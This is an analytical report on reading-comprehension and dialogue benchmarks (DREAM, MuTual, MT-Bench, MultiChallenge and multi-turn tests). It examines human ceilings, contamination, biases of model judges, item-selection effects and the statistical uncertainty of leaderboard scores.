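A pretrained network has hundreds of millions of parameters and already encodes a great deal about language. Fine-tuning adjusts it to use the information that separates correct options from wrong ones. With DREAM's 6,116 training questions, many accidental patterns fit the answers as well as the useful ones do. A pattern that also fits RACE's 87,866 questions is less likely to be accidental.

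MCTest, a set of questions about children's stories, is a good check on this explanation because its creators made two versions in almost the same way, one about a third the size of the other. The smaller version is supposed to be easier, but Jin and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large scored 81.7% on it and 90.5% on the larger one. With the related training data in MMM, the scores were 97.1% and 95.3%, so the smaller version was no longer harder for the network.

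Training on both datasets improved scores on RACE less than on DREAM. For BERT-base, adding DREAM to the training data raised the RACE development score from 66.9% to 67.9%. The small gain makes sense if the benefit comes from extra questions, because DREAM increases RACE's training set by only 7%.

Cui, Jiang and colleagues extended this idea with a system that classifies each option separately as right or wrong, rather than learning to score the correct option above the others. It can therefore also learn from datasets that have no options. A SQuAD question and its answer, for instance, can be used as a correct pair. They trained ALBERT on a mixture of DREAM, RACE, SQuAD 2.0, CoQA and ARC (a set of school science questions) and reached 93.2% on DREAM, which is higher than any score on the leaderboard but below the annotators' score.

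They then left out one dataset at a time. Removing RACE lowered the score by 3.4 points, more than the 2.6 lost by removing DREAM's own training questions. Removing any of the others lowered it by less than a point.

The 3.4-point difference is an overestimate of what RACE adds. The system scored 91.8% without the additional datasets, so adding all of them gained only 1.4 points. The mixture without RACE scored 89.8%, two points below training on DREAM alone. Training on SQuAD, CoQA and ARC may have made the system worse at DREAM's kind of question, and RACE may have offset that. This would fit the poor results that Jin and colleagues had with extraction datasets. But the paper gives only one score for each mixture, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

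Even without DREAM's training questions, the system scored 90.6% on the dialogue test, two points more than ALBERT scores after ordinary fine-tuning on DREAM. It could therefore learn nearly everything it needed for the test from other data, mostly written passages.

This result may have come from the system getting better at drawing conclusions from a text, which helps with both passages and dialogues. The system may also have learned how English exams for Chinese students are written, including what teachers' wrong options tend to look like. Learning the exam style would raise scores on both RACE and DREAM without helping in ordinary conversation. Jin and colleagues' inference results support the first explanation, since SNLI and MultiNLI have no exam-style options and still added about five points. But RACE added two points more than the inference data did, and some of that difference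 could come from familiarity with the exams.

### GPT-4 passes the annotators

The leaderboard contains only systems fine-tuned for the task. The score that passed the human one comes from *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023), which used DREAM as one of its tests of whether general-purpose models can read text with scrambled letters. On the original, unscrambled dialogues, GPT-4 scored 96.7% and its predecessor GPT-3.5-turbo 92.5%. Neither model received examples in its prompt or fine-tuning on DREAM for the experiment.

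Cao and colleagues used 1,025 development and test questions labeled by question type. Sun and colleagues published such labels for the quarter of the questions that their annotators answered, about 1,020. GPT-4 and the annotators therefore probably answered the same questions, which is rare in such comparisons. The annotators averaged 94.7% over both sets, so GPT-4 led by two points, or about 20 questions. Another pair of careful readers could perhaps close that gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, without any training for the task, matched the best system on the leaderboard.

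GPT-4 may have been trained on some of the questions. The exams were on public websites before 2019, and the dataset has been available for download with its answers since then. Cao and colleagues used recent news questions for their main experiments because models were unlikely to have memorised them.

To estimate how well a model can do without the dialogue, one of their control tests replaced the letters in the dialogue with random ones but left the numerals, the question and the options readable. GPT-4 still answered 46.5% correctly, well above the 33% expected from guessing. It may have recognised some questions, ruled out implausible options or used the remaining numbers, and the test can't distinguish between these. The other 50 points of GPT-4's normal score depended on a readable dialogue, so clues in the options are unlikely to explain most of that score. Memory remains a possible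 explanation, since a familiar dialogue could also help a model recall the answer.

Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a still higher score of 98.77% for multiple-choice question answering on DREAM, which would be slightly above the ceiling. The site doesn't cite a paper or specify which questions the system answered, so the score isn't evidence that a system has passed the ceiling. The best score Wizwand lists for the DREAM test set is 91.8%.

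Even a well-documented score of 98.77% would not show whether a model had passed the ceiling. The ceiling is estimated from about 510 test questions with a standard error of half a percentage point, so the true share of valid questions could easily be 98% or 99%. GPT-4 was already within two points of the ceiling in 2023, which leaves little room to distinguish newer, stronger models on this test.

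## MuTual: choosing the next line of a conversation

MuTual comes from English listening exams for Chinese students. The system reads the beginning of a conversation and picks the next line from four candidates, rather than answering questions as in DREAM. When Cui and colleagues released it in April 2020, their best system picked correctly 71.3% of the time, compared with 93.8% for three language-processing experts. Another system reached 91.6% later that year, and in December 2022 one beat the experts by a single question. On MuTual-plus, a variant in which one candidate is a request to repeat the last remark, that system was still 8.5 points behind people.

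### Near-human scores on Ubuntu chats

In many earlier tests of this kind, the wrong candidates came from unrelated conversations. A well-known example is the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. As Zhang and Zhao describe it, systems train on a million conversation-reply pairs, then have to pick the real next message from ten candidates, nine of them from other chats. If someone asks how to get a wireless card working, a reply that mentions drivers is probably right, because the others are likely to be about something else.

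Zhang and Zhao also collected scores for the corpus. A simple recurrent network, an older design that reads one word at a time, scored 63.8% in 2015. By 2019, networks that compared each candidate reply with every message in the chat had reached 80.0%. BERT, fine-tuned in the usual way, scored only 0.8 points higher. A version of BERT with further pretraining on dialogue text reached 85.8% and ranked the right reply in its top five 98.5% of the time. Cui and colleagues describe such results as close to human performance but give no human score for the corpus.

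Yet chatbots still often contradicted common sense or what had already been said in the conversation. Cui and colleagues suspected that existing tests missed this problem because systems could answer most questions by matching words. They wanted a test in which all the candidate replies fit the topic but only one makes sense.

### From an exam question to four replies

MuTual uses two-person conversations from listening exams on public websites. Speech recognition software transcribed the recordings, and annotators corrected the transcripts. Five annotators then turned the exam questions into candidate replies. These annotators were graduate students of English in China who had passed the country's highest test for English majors, and they practised on 170 items until their work was accurate enough.

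In one conversation, a man tells a woman that she has forgotten her phone and asks whether she enjoyed her dinner. She says that everything was perfect, that taking the whole family out is usually hard, and that Johnny had his own place to play at the man's restaurant. The exam question behind this item seems to have been about the relationship between the two speakers.

The annotator first cut the conversation after the clues to the answer had appeared. The next step was to write the man's next line in four versions:

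- The correct exam answer, that he works at the restaurant and she is a customer, became a reply in which he thanks her for the compliment.
- The two wrong exam answers became replies to the wrong person. In one, he says goodbye to a brother. In the other, he tells "honey" to hurry or they will be late for dinner.
- The last reply also starts from the correct exam answer but contains a different mistake. The man apologises because she didn't have a good time.

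To choose correctly, a reader has to work out who the man is and also notice that the woman is happy.

Annotators were encouraged to reuse phrases from the conversation in the wrong replies. About 10% of the words in both the right and the wrong replies appear in the conversation, so shared words do little to identify the right one. A method that picks the reply worded most like the conversation, giving more weight to rare words, scored 27.9% on MuTual, hardly better than guessing, compared with 55.0% on the Ubuntu corpus.

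Cui and colleagues also sorted a sample of test items by the kind of reasoning involved. In 31%, the reader has to predict what a speaker intends to do. Another 24% require combining several facts, 16% depend on the situation or the speakers' relationship, and 13% depend on a speaker's attitude. Arithmetic is involved in 7%, and the remaining 9% need other kinds of common sense.

MuTual has 8,860 items from 6,371 conversations. Of these items, 7,088 are for training, 886 for development and 886 for testing, and all items from the same conversation are in the same set. Cui and colleagues keep the test answers secret and score the predictions that teams send them.

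Two inspectors checked the items and discarded any that seemed to have a wrong answer or more than one right one. Even so, Cui and colleagues acknowledge that some of the wrong replies could be reasonable in extreme cases. Unlike DREAM, MuTual has no separate estimate of how many of its questions are valid, so it isn't clear how many of the experts' 55 or so errors were due to flawed questions.

### A small baseline made the gap look larger

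At first, MuTual looked very difficult. DAM, a matching network that had scored 76.7% on the Ubuntu corpus, scored 24.1%, slightly below chance. Cui and colleagues concluded that text matching can't handle reasoning problems. But DAM also had far less training data on MuTual, about 7,000 conversations compared with a million pairs for Ubuntu. Older networks without pretraining had also struggled on DREAM, whose training set is similarly small.

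The pretrained networks BERT and RoBERTa did much better, scoring 64.8% and 71.3%, although RoBERTa was still 22.5 points below the experts. GPT-2, an OpenAI model that predicts the next word, scored only 33.2% when it picked the reply that made the whole conversation most predictable. Fine-tuning on the correct replies raised this to 39.2%.

The gap of 22.5 points depended on which version of RoBERTa Cui and colleagues used. According to their article for Microsoft Research, they used RoBERTa-base, the smaller of the two standard sizes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Filling the Gap of Utterance-aware and Speaker-aware Representation for Multi-turn Dialogue*, later tested both sizes of three pretrained networks on the development set. ELECTRA, the newest of the three, is pretrained to detect words that another network has swapped into a text.

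| Pretrained network | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 65.3 | 69.1 |
| RoBERTa | 70.9 | 83.4 |
| ELECTRA | 76.2 | 90.6 |

Teams had been using RoBERTa-large on DREAM since October 2019. If Cui and colleagues had used it, the initial gap would probably have been about ten points. With ELECTRA-large, which came out at about the same time as MuTual, it would have been three or four. Much of the rapid rise that followed therefore came from teams trying existing networks, so it is weak evidence of how fast the technology was improving in 2020.

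The large version of ELECTRA scores seven points higher than the large version of RoBERTa, a surprisingly big lead. ELECTRA's pretraining involves finding words that don't belong in a text. This may suit MuTual particularly well, since it is a little like ruling out replies that don't fit a conversation. No one seems to have tested this explanation on MuTual.

### From 71% to 94%

The table shows some of the main results on the hidden test sets. A dash means the papers below give no test score for that system.

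| Reported | System | MuTual | MuTual-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | RoBERTa-base | 71.3 | 62.6 |
| 2020 | RoBERTa + OCN | 86.7 | – |
| 2020 | ELECTRA-large | 90.0 | – |
| 2020 | MDFN | 91.6 | – |
| 2021 | DAPO | 91.6 | 83.6 |
| 2021 | GRN | 91.5 | 84.1 |
| 2022 | BiDeN | 93.0 | 84.5 |
| December 2022 | IRRGN | 93.9 | 84.5 |
| | *Three experts* | *93.8* | *93.0* |

MDFN, the system that Liu and colleagues first described in September 2020, adds a layer to ELECTRA that keeps track of who said what. In an ordinary network of this type, every word can draw on every other word in the conversation. The attention formula is the same kind as in DUMA, with one extra term:

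softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d + M) V

Here Q, K and V all come from the words of the conversation. M is a mask, with 0 for each pair of words that may interact and minus infinity for every other pair. The softmax function turns minus infinity into a weight of zero, so the masked words have no influence. MDFN runs four copies of this calculation, each with a different mask. Each word draws only on its own utterance in the first copy, only on the other utterances in the second, only on words from the same speaker in the third, and only on words from the other speaker in the fourth. MDFN then combines the four results.

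This raised ELECTRA's test score by 1.6 points, or about 14 questions. On the development set, the score rose from 90.3% to 92.3% in one comparison. Liu and colleagues also tried 18 variations of the design on that set, which scored between 90.1% and 91.8%, some no better than ELECTRA alone. Part of the best version's lead is probably luck, because it was the best of so many, but most of the gain carried over to the hidden test.

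DAPO gives ELECTRA extra pretraining designed for dialogue, and GRN represents the conversation as a graph of connected utterances. *Back to the Future* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2022) presents BiDeN, which also builds on ELECTRA and uses masks to separate what comes before an utterance from what comes after it. BiDeN scored 93.5% on the development set, compared with 90.7% for ELECTRA. When Li and colleagues kept BiDeN's additional layers but removed the masks, the score was 92.3%, so more than half of the gain came from making the network larger.

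IRRGN was the first system to score higher than the human experts (Deng, Dai and colleagues, *IRRGN*, 2022). It compares the four candidate replies with each other, passes information between the candidates and the utterances, and then compares the candidates again. It also uses a very large version of DeBERTa instead of ELECTRA, so some of its advantage over BiDeN may come from the pretrained network.

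### How far below the experts was 91.6%?

IRRGN's lead over the experts is 0.1 points, which on a test of 886 questions is one correct answer. Even MDFN's deficit of 2.2 points in 2020 was only about 20 questions. Using the standard error formula from earlier, the uncertainty is 0.93 points for MDFN and 0.81 for the experts. For the difference between them, it is

√(0.93² + 0.81²) ≈ 1.23

The gap is therefore about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 usually required to rule out chance. A question-by-question comparison could give a clearer result, but the published results contain only totals.

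The experts were probably better than MDFN, but the test was too small to show this reliably from total scores. It also doesn't reliably separate the best systems. IRRGN scored 2.3 points higher than MDFN, about 1.9 standard errors, so even two years of progress among the top systems could be mostly chance. GRN, MDFN and DAPO all scored within a tenth of a point of each other, so MuTual was close to saturation by 2021.

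The human score was much easier to reach on R@2, the share of items on which the correct reply is among the top two. The experts scored 97.1%. In 2020, a leaderboard system called UMN scored 97.3%, although its R@1 was only 87.0%. UMN may have been good at narrowing the choice to two replies but bad at choosing between them. Or the experts may have concentrated on picking the best reply and paid less attention to ranking the others.

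### Choosing a reply without the conversation

Cui and colleagues ran several tests to check whether MuTual requires reading the conversation. They used two RoBERTa systems, one that scores each candidate reply separately and one that processes all four together before choosing.

In one test, Cui and colleagues removed the whole conversation and left only the four replies. The first system's score fell from 71.3% to 43.7%, and the second's from 68.6% to 47.7%. They took the drop as evidence that the conversation matters and that the dataset is of good quality. But both lower scores are still far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the replies must contain clues of their own, even though they had intended every wrong reply to be logical when read without the conversation.

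Some of these clues may come from the way annotators wrote the replies. In the restaurant example, the man is a waiter in two of the replies, a brother in one and a husband in another. Both waiter replies come from the correct exam answer. A system that learned to look for such pairs could rule out the other two replies without reading the conversation. Guessing between the two that are left would make it right half the time, which is close to the second system's 47.7%.

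This would also explain why the system that considers the replies together led when the conversation was removed, even though it trailed when the conversation was included. But that lead was only four points, which could be chance, and Cui and colleagues did not test the explanation. Some wrong replies may also sound odd on their own.

A system may use clues in the replies when it has nothing else and still rely on the conversation when it is there, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of RoBERTa's score came from shortcuts. On the other hand, Cui and colleagues removed the conversation only during testing. A system trained on the replies alone might find more clues and score higher than 47.7%.

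Clues in the replies can't easily explain most of the later systems' scores. ELECTRA's 90.0% is 42 points above the best score without the conversation. A stronger network might find more clues than RoBERTa did, but it would need far more to get near 90%. It is harder to rule out a smaller effect, where a learned preference for one style of reply decides between two that both seem possible after reading the conversation. This could decide a few dozen questions, which is more than the number separating MDFN from the experts.

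Cui and colleagues also put the utterances in a random order. This lowered the second system's score by only 3.8 points, so the system made little use of the order. One explanation is that RoBERTa treated the conversation as a collection of facts and did not follow how it developed. Another is that many of the questions don't depend on the order. A reader of the shuffled restaurant conversation could still tell that the woman was a satisfied customer. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to give people the shuffled conversations too.

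The results for BiDeN suggest that the order of utterances helps a little. Its masks, which separate earlier utterances from later ones, added 1.2 points on the development set, or only about 11 questions.

Longer conversations weren't clearly harder either. The first RoBERTa system scored 73.1% on conversations with two turns, 63.5% on those with four and 71.2% on the longest group. Cui and colleagues conclude that MuTual's difficulty comes from reasoning rather than from complicated conversations. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a system can keep track of a long discussion.

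In some of its errors, RoBERTa seems to have missed a simple conclusion. In one conversation, a man says it is 5 p.m. and that New York is six hours behind. The correct reply says it is 11 a.m. there, but RoBERTa chose one asking whether it is also 5 p.m. In another, a man describes the flat he wants to rent near a university, and RoBERTa chose a reply about enrolment, perhaps because of the word "university". A system that chooses replies by matching topics would make this kind of mistake, which MuTual was designed to expose.

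### MuTual-plus: when no reply fits

On MuTual, one of the four candidate replies is always right, so a system only has to pick the best one. A real chatbot that selects its replies from a fixed collection may have none that fits. It should then say something safe, such as "Could you repeat that?"

To test this, Cui and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen candidate in each item with a safe reply. The original correct reply remained the answer unless it was the one replaced, in which case the safe reply became the answer. In the restaurant example, "Could you repeat that?" would be wrong if the candidates still included the man thanking the woman for her compliment. If it replaced that reply, it would be the answer, because it is better than apologising or calling her "honey".

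People scored 93.0% on MuTual-plus, about the same as on MuTual. Li and colleagues report that ELECTRA's development score fell from 90.7% on MuTual to 82.6% on MuTual-plus. BiDeN's fell from 93.5% to 83.9%.

A rough calculation shows where the errors might be. With four candidates, the random choice should remove the correct reply in about a quarter of the items. If a is the system's accuracy when the correct reply is still there, and b its accuracy when it is not, then

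score = ¾a + ¼b

If ELECTRA did as well as on MuTual whenever the correct reply was available, a would be 90.7%, and b would have to be about 58% to give a total of 82.6%. The same assumption for people, with a at 93.8%, gives a b of about 91%. On this estimate, ELECTRA would miss about 42% of the items in which every ordinary reply was wrong, and people would miss about 9%. The real split could be different, because a system may also wrongly choose the safe reply when the correct one is available. Separate scores for the two kinds of item would show it.

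As on SQuAD 2.0, comparing candidates with each other isn't enough. The system also needs a standard for rejecting all of them.

Cui and colleagues also trained their two RoBERTa systems on ordinary MuTual and tested them on MuTual-plus, and both did worse than when they were trained on MuTual-plus, which includes safe replies. The system that scores each reply separately fell from 62.6% to 55.8%, and the system that considers the replies together fell from 64.3% to 40.2%. The second system had probably learned to use relationships among the four replies, which a safe reply disrupts. This fits the idea that it was using pairs of similar replies, although it could also have had trouble because it had never seen a safe reply.

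The best systems of 2022, BiDeN and IRRGN, both scored 84.5% on the MuTual-plus test, 8.5 points below people. This gap is about 75 questions, or almost six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. On ordinary MuTual, the same two systems were within a point of the experts. The two tests use the same conversations and differ in only one candidate reply per question, so changing that reply was enough to turn a near tie into a clear human lead.

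Scores on MuTual-plus are easy to confuse with those on MuTual. BERT scored 64.8% on MuTual and 51.4% on MuTual-plus, but Liu and colleagues list the 51.4% in their MuTual results.

### ChatGPT without training examples

All of the systems above had trained on thousands of MuTual conversations. In *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two OpenAI models in June 2023, giving them only instructions. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) scored 76.2%, and an earlier GPT-3.5 model scored 75.2%. Qin and colleagues see the difference as a sign of ChatGPT's ability in dialogue, but it is only about nine questions and could easily be chance.

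The paper compares these scores with BiDeN's 93.5%, which comes from the development set. Since the test answers are secret, ChatGPT was probably tested on the development questions too, so the comparison should be fair. ChatGPT scored 17 points lower than BiDeN, a much smaller network trained for the task.

GPT-3.5-turbo did much better on DREAM, where it scored 92.5% without any training examples. Both benchmarks come from English exams, so the language is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. DREAM items have only three options and include a question that specifies what to look for. On MuTual, the model has to work out what makes a reply wrong. Fine-tuned systems can learn this from the training items, along with any habits of the annotators. Different instructions might also have improved ChatGPT's score.

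Chatbots of this kind also write their replies instead of choosing them from a list. *BotChat* (2023) uses conversations from MuTual's test set as openings and has language models continue them. For direct comparisons between models, it uses 222 openings with at least four utterances each, and another language model judges the results. In a separate test of single dialogues, several open models did well in conversations of four or eight utterances but fell far behind GPT-4 at 16.

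## Multi-turn chat tests for current models: MT-Bench and MultiChallenge

On MuTual, a system chooses one of four replies, but a chatbot has to write its own. Once general-purpose models could do this well, researchers stopped training each system on thousands of benchmark examples and simply gave it the conversation. Many different replies can be good, so there was no fixed answer key, and researchers often had another language model grade the replies.

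MT-Bench, the best-known early multi-turn chat test, came out in June 2023, and leading models soon got near-perfect scores. In January 2025, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, released a harder test, MultiChallenge. The best score on it rose from 41.4% at release to 75.5% in April 2026.

### Eighty questions and a model judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions written by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths, coding and role play. One question first asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. Another gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), which is 0. The second turn asks for the x at which f(x) = 0, so a model that uses its first answer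 already has the solution.

GPT-4 scores each reply from 1 to 10 or compares two models' replies. In a comparison, it picks the better reply or declares a tie. Its verdicts matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

To check for errors in the judging, Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed model judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and two other models did worse. People might also struggle to choose between such similar answers, but they would have less reason to prefer whichever came first. One remedy is to count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders.

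Some judges favoured padded answers too. When the researchers took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the list, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 each chose the padded version 21 times, while GPT-4 did so twice. GPT-4 was much less reliable at grading maths, where it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When it had a correct solution to compare against, it did so in three.

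Later models still had this problem. In *JudgeBench* (2024), GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, scored 56.6% at picking the better of two answers in difficult pairs, even though its instructions told it to write its own answer first. Guessing would be right about half the time.

MT-Bench has no human score, because people judged the replies but didn't write any. A near-perfect score therefore means that the judge found almost nothing to mark down, and can't show whether a model converses as well as a person. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all scored close to the maximum on MT-Bench, and that the test no longer separated leading models. MT-Bench was therefore saturated, though some of the tie may come from the judge. A model may not detect what makes one reply better than another if it couldn't have written the better one.

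### Remembering the nut allergy

MultiChallenge consists of 273 conversations, with an average of five turns and about 1,230 words. The model reads the conversation and writes one reply to the last message. There are four categories:

- Instruction retention: A user planning a children's film festival says at the start never to recommend films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. Later the user asks for historical films without repeating the rule.
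- Inference memory: A user looking for a restaurant mentions that his or her girlfriend has nut allergies, and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her.
- Version editing: A user changes a schedule several times, then wants to return to the plan as it stood before one particular change.
- Self-coherence: An earlier reply told the user to register an e-reader after connecting it to wifi. The user now asks whether the only step left is to choose a book. The model should mention registration instead of agreeing.

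Multiple-choice tests require much less of this. If one of MuTual's four candidates were a recipe with almonds, a system could compare it with the others and might detect the problem. On MultiChallenge, the model must account for the allergy while writing, without a reminder in the last message. Version editing also depends on the order of events, which had little effect on RoBERTa's performance on MuTual.

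Like the older tests, MultiChallenge gives the model a fixed conversation history. A different model may have written the assistant's side, so the self-coherence questions test whether a model stays consistent with replies presented as its own, even if it would have answered differently.

### A yes/no question for the judge

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues first gave a model judge the whole conversation and the criteria for passing. Its verdicts matched those of experienced human raters only about 37% of the time. The six models they tested passed only about 23% of the items on average, so a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with the raters about 77% of the time. The model judge must have passed many replies that the raters rejected, probably because it missed the same details as the models it was marking.

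To solve this, a person wrote a yes/no question for each conversation, such as whether any of the suggested recipes contains nuts. The judge answers the question from the final reply alone, so it doesn't need the earlier mention of the allergy. Its agreement with people rose to about 94%, and the models' scores under human and automatic marking differed by less than two points.

These errors matter more as scores rise. If a judge wrongly failed 6% of good replies, a perfect model would score 94%. The yes/no question also covers only one requirement, so a dull or badly written recipe without nuts can pass.

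### Difficulty from the selection of items

To build the test, a program had one model plan a conversation, a second play the user and a third reply. The second model's task was to make the third fail. When the third failed, trained annotators edited the conversation, and reviewers kept it only if at least three of six leading models failed on it.

This rule keeps the models' average on those replies at or below 50%, because at least half of them fail on every item. It is therefore less striking that all six scored below 50%, although an individual model could have scored higher and the actual average of 23% is far below the limit. The scores also don't measure how often these models fail in ordinary conversations, because the developers discarded conversations that went well.

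The rule also distorts comparisons with models outside the six, as Sirdeshmukh and colleagues acknowledge. With automatic marking, GPT-4o scored 12.9%, and Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored 16.9%. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but GPT-4o should have been far ahead. GPT-4o's failures had helped determine which items were kept, so the test contains many that it had already failed. Bowman and Dahl warned of this effect in 2021.

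Selection does not fully explain the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (41.4%, the highest score) and OpenAI's o1-preview (37.2%) were among the six models used in the selection, yet they scored well above all the open models that had played no part in it. The number of turns also had no visible effect on scores, so length alone does not explain the difficulty.

### From 41% to 76% in fifteen months

Google's Gemini 3 Pro led Scale AI's *MultiChallenge* leaderboard on 3 February 2026, with 65.7%. By 24 April, three newer models ranked above it. The table shows some of the scores from that date, with the leaderboard's margins of error. "Thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it replies.

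| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 75.5 ± 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.4 ± 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 69.2 ± 3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.7 ± 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1, thinking | 63.4 ± 2.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.4 ± 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 59.0 ± 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without thinking | 56.0 ± 1.1 |
| GPT-5.1, without thinking | 51.2 ± 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 37.2 ± 2.2 |

MultiChallenge scores have risen since January 2025, but they are not fully comparable because the test changed during that time. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel) reports that Scale replaced the judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose judgments match people's more closely, and revised about 54 of the 273 items to make them less ambiguous. Clearer items could raise scores even if the models had not improved.

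Scores on the revised list should be easier to compare with each other. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores 56.6%, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scores 69.2%, a gain of almost 13 points in eleven months. In the February update, Scale AI noted that OpenAI's scores had levelled off, with only 0.2 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 Pro then scored almost six points higher.

The margins of error are too narrow for comparing models' general ability. With 273 items, a score of 70% should have a 95% interval of about plus or minus 5.4 points. A margin of half a point, like Kimi's, probably reflects only how much the score varies when the same items are run again. Settings can also affect scores more than the choice of model. With thinking on, GPT-5.1 scores 12 points higher and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 19 points lower, and the leaderboard includes no explanation for the drop.

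MultiChallenge was not saturated in April 2026. The top three models were too close to rank, and the leaderboard's rule puts them all in first place, but the best score had risen almost ten points in under three months. At that pace it would have reached 90% in August 2026. At the pace of OpenAI's models over the previous year, it would reach 90% in spring 2027. Models released after April could therefore already be close to the limit. That limit is unknown because the test has no human score and no estimate of how many items are still flawed.

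### One instruction in several pieces

Users often leave out details and add them later. To measure how much this matters, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces.

One instruction is a maths problem that asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts one message at a time. A model that answers before it receives the melting rate will give three hours and then have to revise that answer.

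GPT-4o-mini simulated the user in tests of 15 models from eight families, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. Each model attempted every instruction ten times in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations in total. In a control condition, the model received all the pieces in one message. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1.

| Task | What the model writes | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
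|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database | A database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Actions | Commands for other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths | The answer to a word problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summary | A summary with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower in relative terms when the pieces came over several turns, so a score of 90 would fall to about 55. With all the pieces in one message, models kept 95% of their original score, so splitting the instruction lost little information. The conversations even had one advantage, because a model could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct. Laban and colleagues checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that errors by the simulated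 user or in the marking had disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2% of them.

They separate what a model can do from how consistently it does it. For each instruction, they define

aptitude = 90th percentile of the ten scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by only 16% in conversations, while unreliability more than doubled. But these measures are coarse for tasks marked right or wrong. A model that succeeds six times out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, while one that always succeeds has 100 and 0. A fall in accuracy from 100% to 60% would therefore count entirely as unreliability. The result does show that models could still solve most of the problems in their better runs.

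Models often answered too early, filled in missing details with guesses and then relied on their earlier answers. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when given all the information in one message and 59.1% when it was spread over several turns. When the user restated everything in a final message, the score rose only to 76.6%, so something earlier in the conversation was still lowering it.

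None of the older benchmarks covered in this report could have revealed this. On DREAM and MuTual, the conversation is complete before the system answers, and CoQA and QuAC replace a system's wrong answers with correct ones. Here the model has to recognise that information is missing and recover from its own mistakes.

### The same test on newer models

Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards. The drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026). The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the article describes the new drop as relative to scores when models get all the pieces in one message. Measured that way, the 2025 drop would have been about 36%.

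*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same six kinds of task. On a scale of 0 to 100, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points in conversations, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in Laban and colleagues' experiment. That nine-point difference between studies is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and Luna, so only comparisons within a study are safe. In this study, newer models had the two smallest losses, but all five models still did clearly worse in conversations.

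Li and colleagues then tested whether a model's own earlier replies caused the loss. They replayed the conversations, replacing every reply except the last with "Acknowledged." The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, which recovers only about a seventh of the average loss. But the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22 points on Actions and fell by 13 on Code, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful work. On tasks scored as right or wrong, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these results would probably have changed on any second run, since the models' replies sometimes varied even with randomness set to zero.

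To check whether the shorter text caused the gain, they repeated "Acknowledged." to match the length of each original reply. On a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was almost the same, 6.8 points compared with 6.9.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) reports a similar drop on questions that require combining several facts, and the drop remained when the model was given a search tool. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. The second result is weaker evidence that conversation itself lowers scores, because the follow-up questions differ from the first ones and may be harder.

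### Thirty-three turns of basketball and ice hockey

Most of these conversations are short. *MARS-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses much longer ones, averaging 33 turns per game, built from written commentary in English and Chinese on 120 professional basketball and ice hockey games. The model receives the commentary in instalments, keeps track of the score and answers other questions. Some are about events many turns earlier, some require calculations from several events, and some are unrelated maths problems. Others test whether the model follows instructions about when to use a particular format.

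Judging is easier here than on MT-Bench because official game records supply the answers. The judge marks each reply against a checklist. For example, on a question about which team would lead without a certain player's points, a reply can earn half the marks for the correct team and half for the correct margin.

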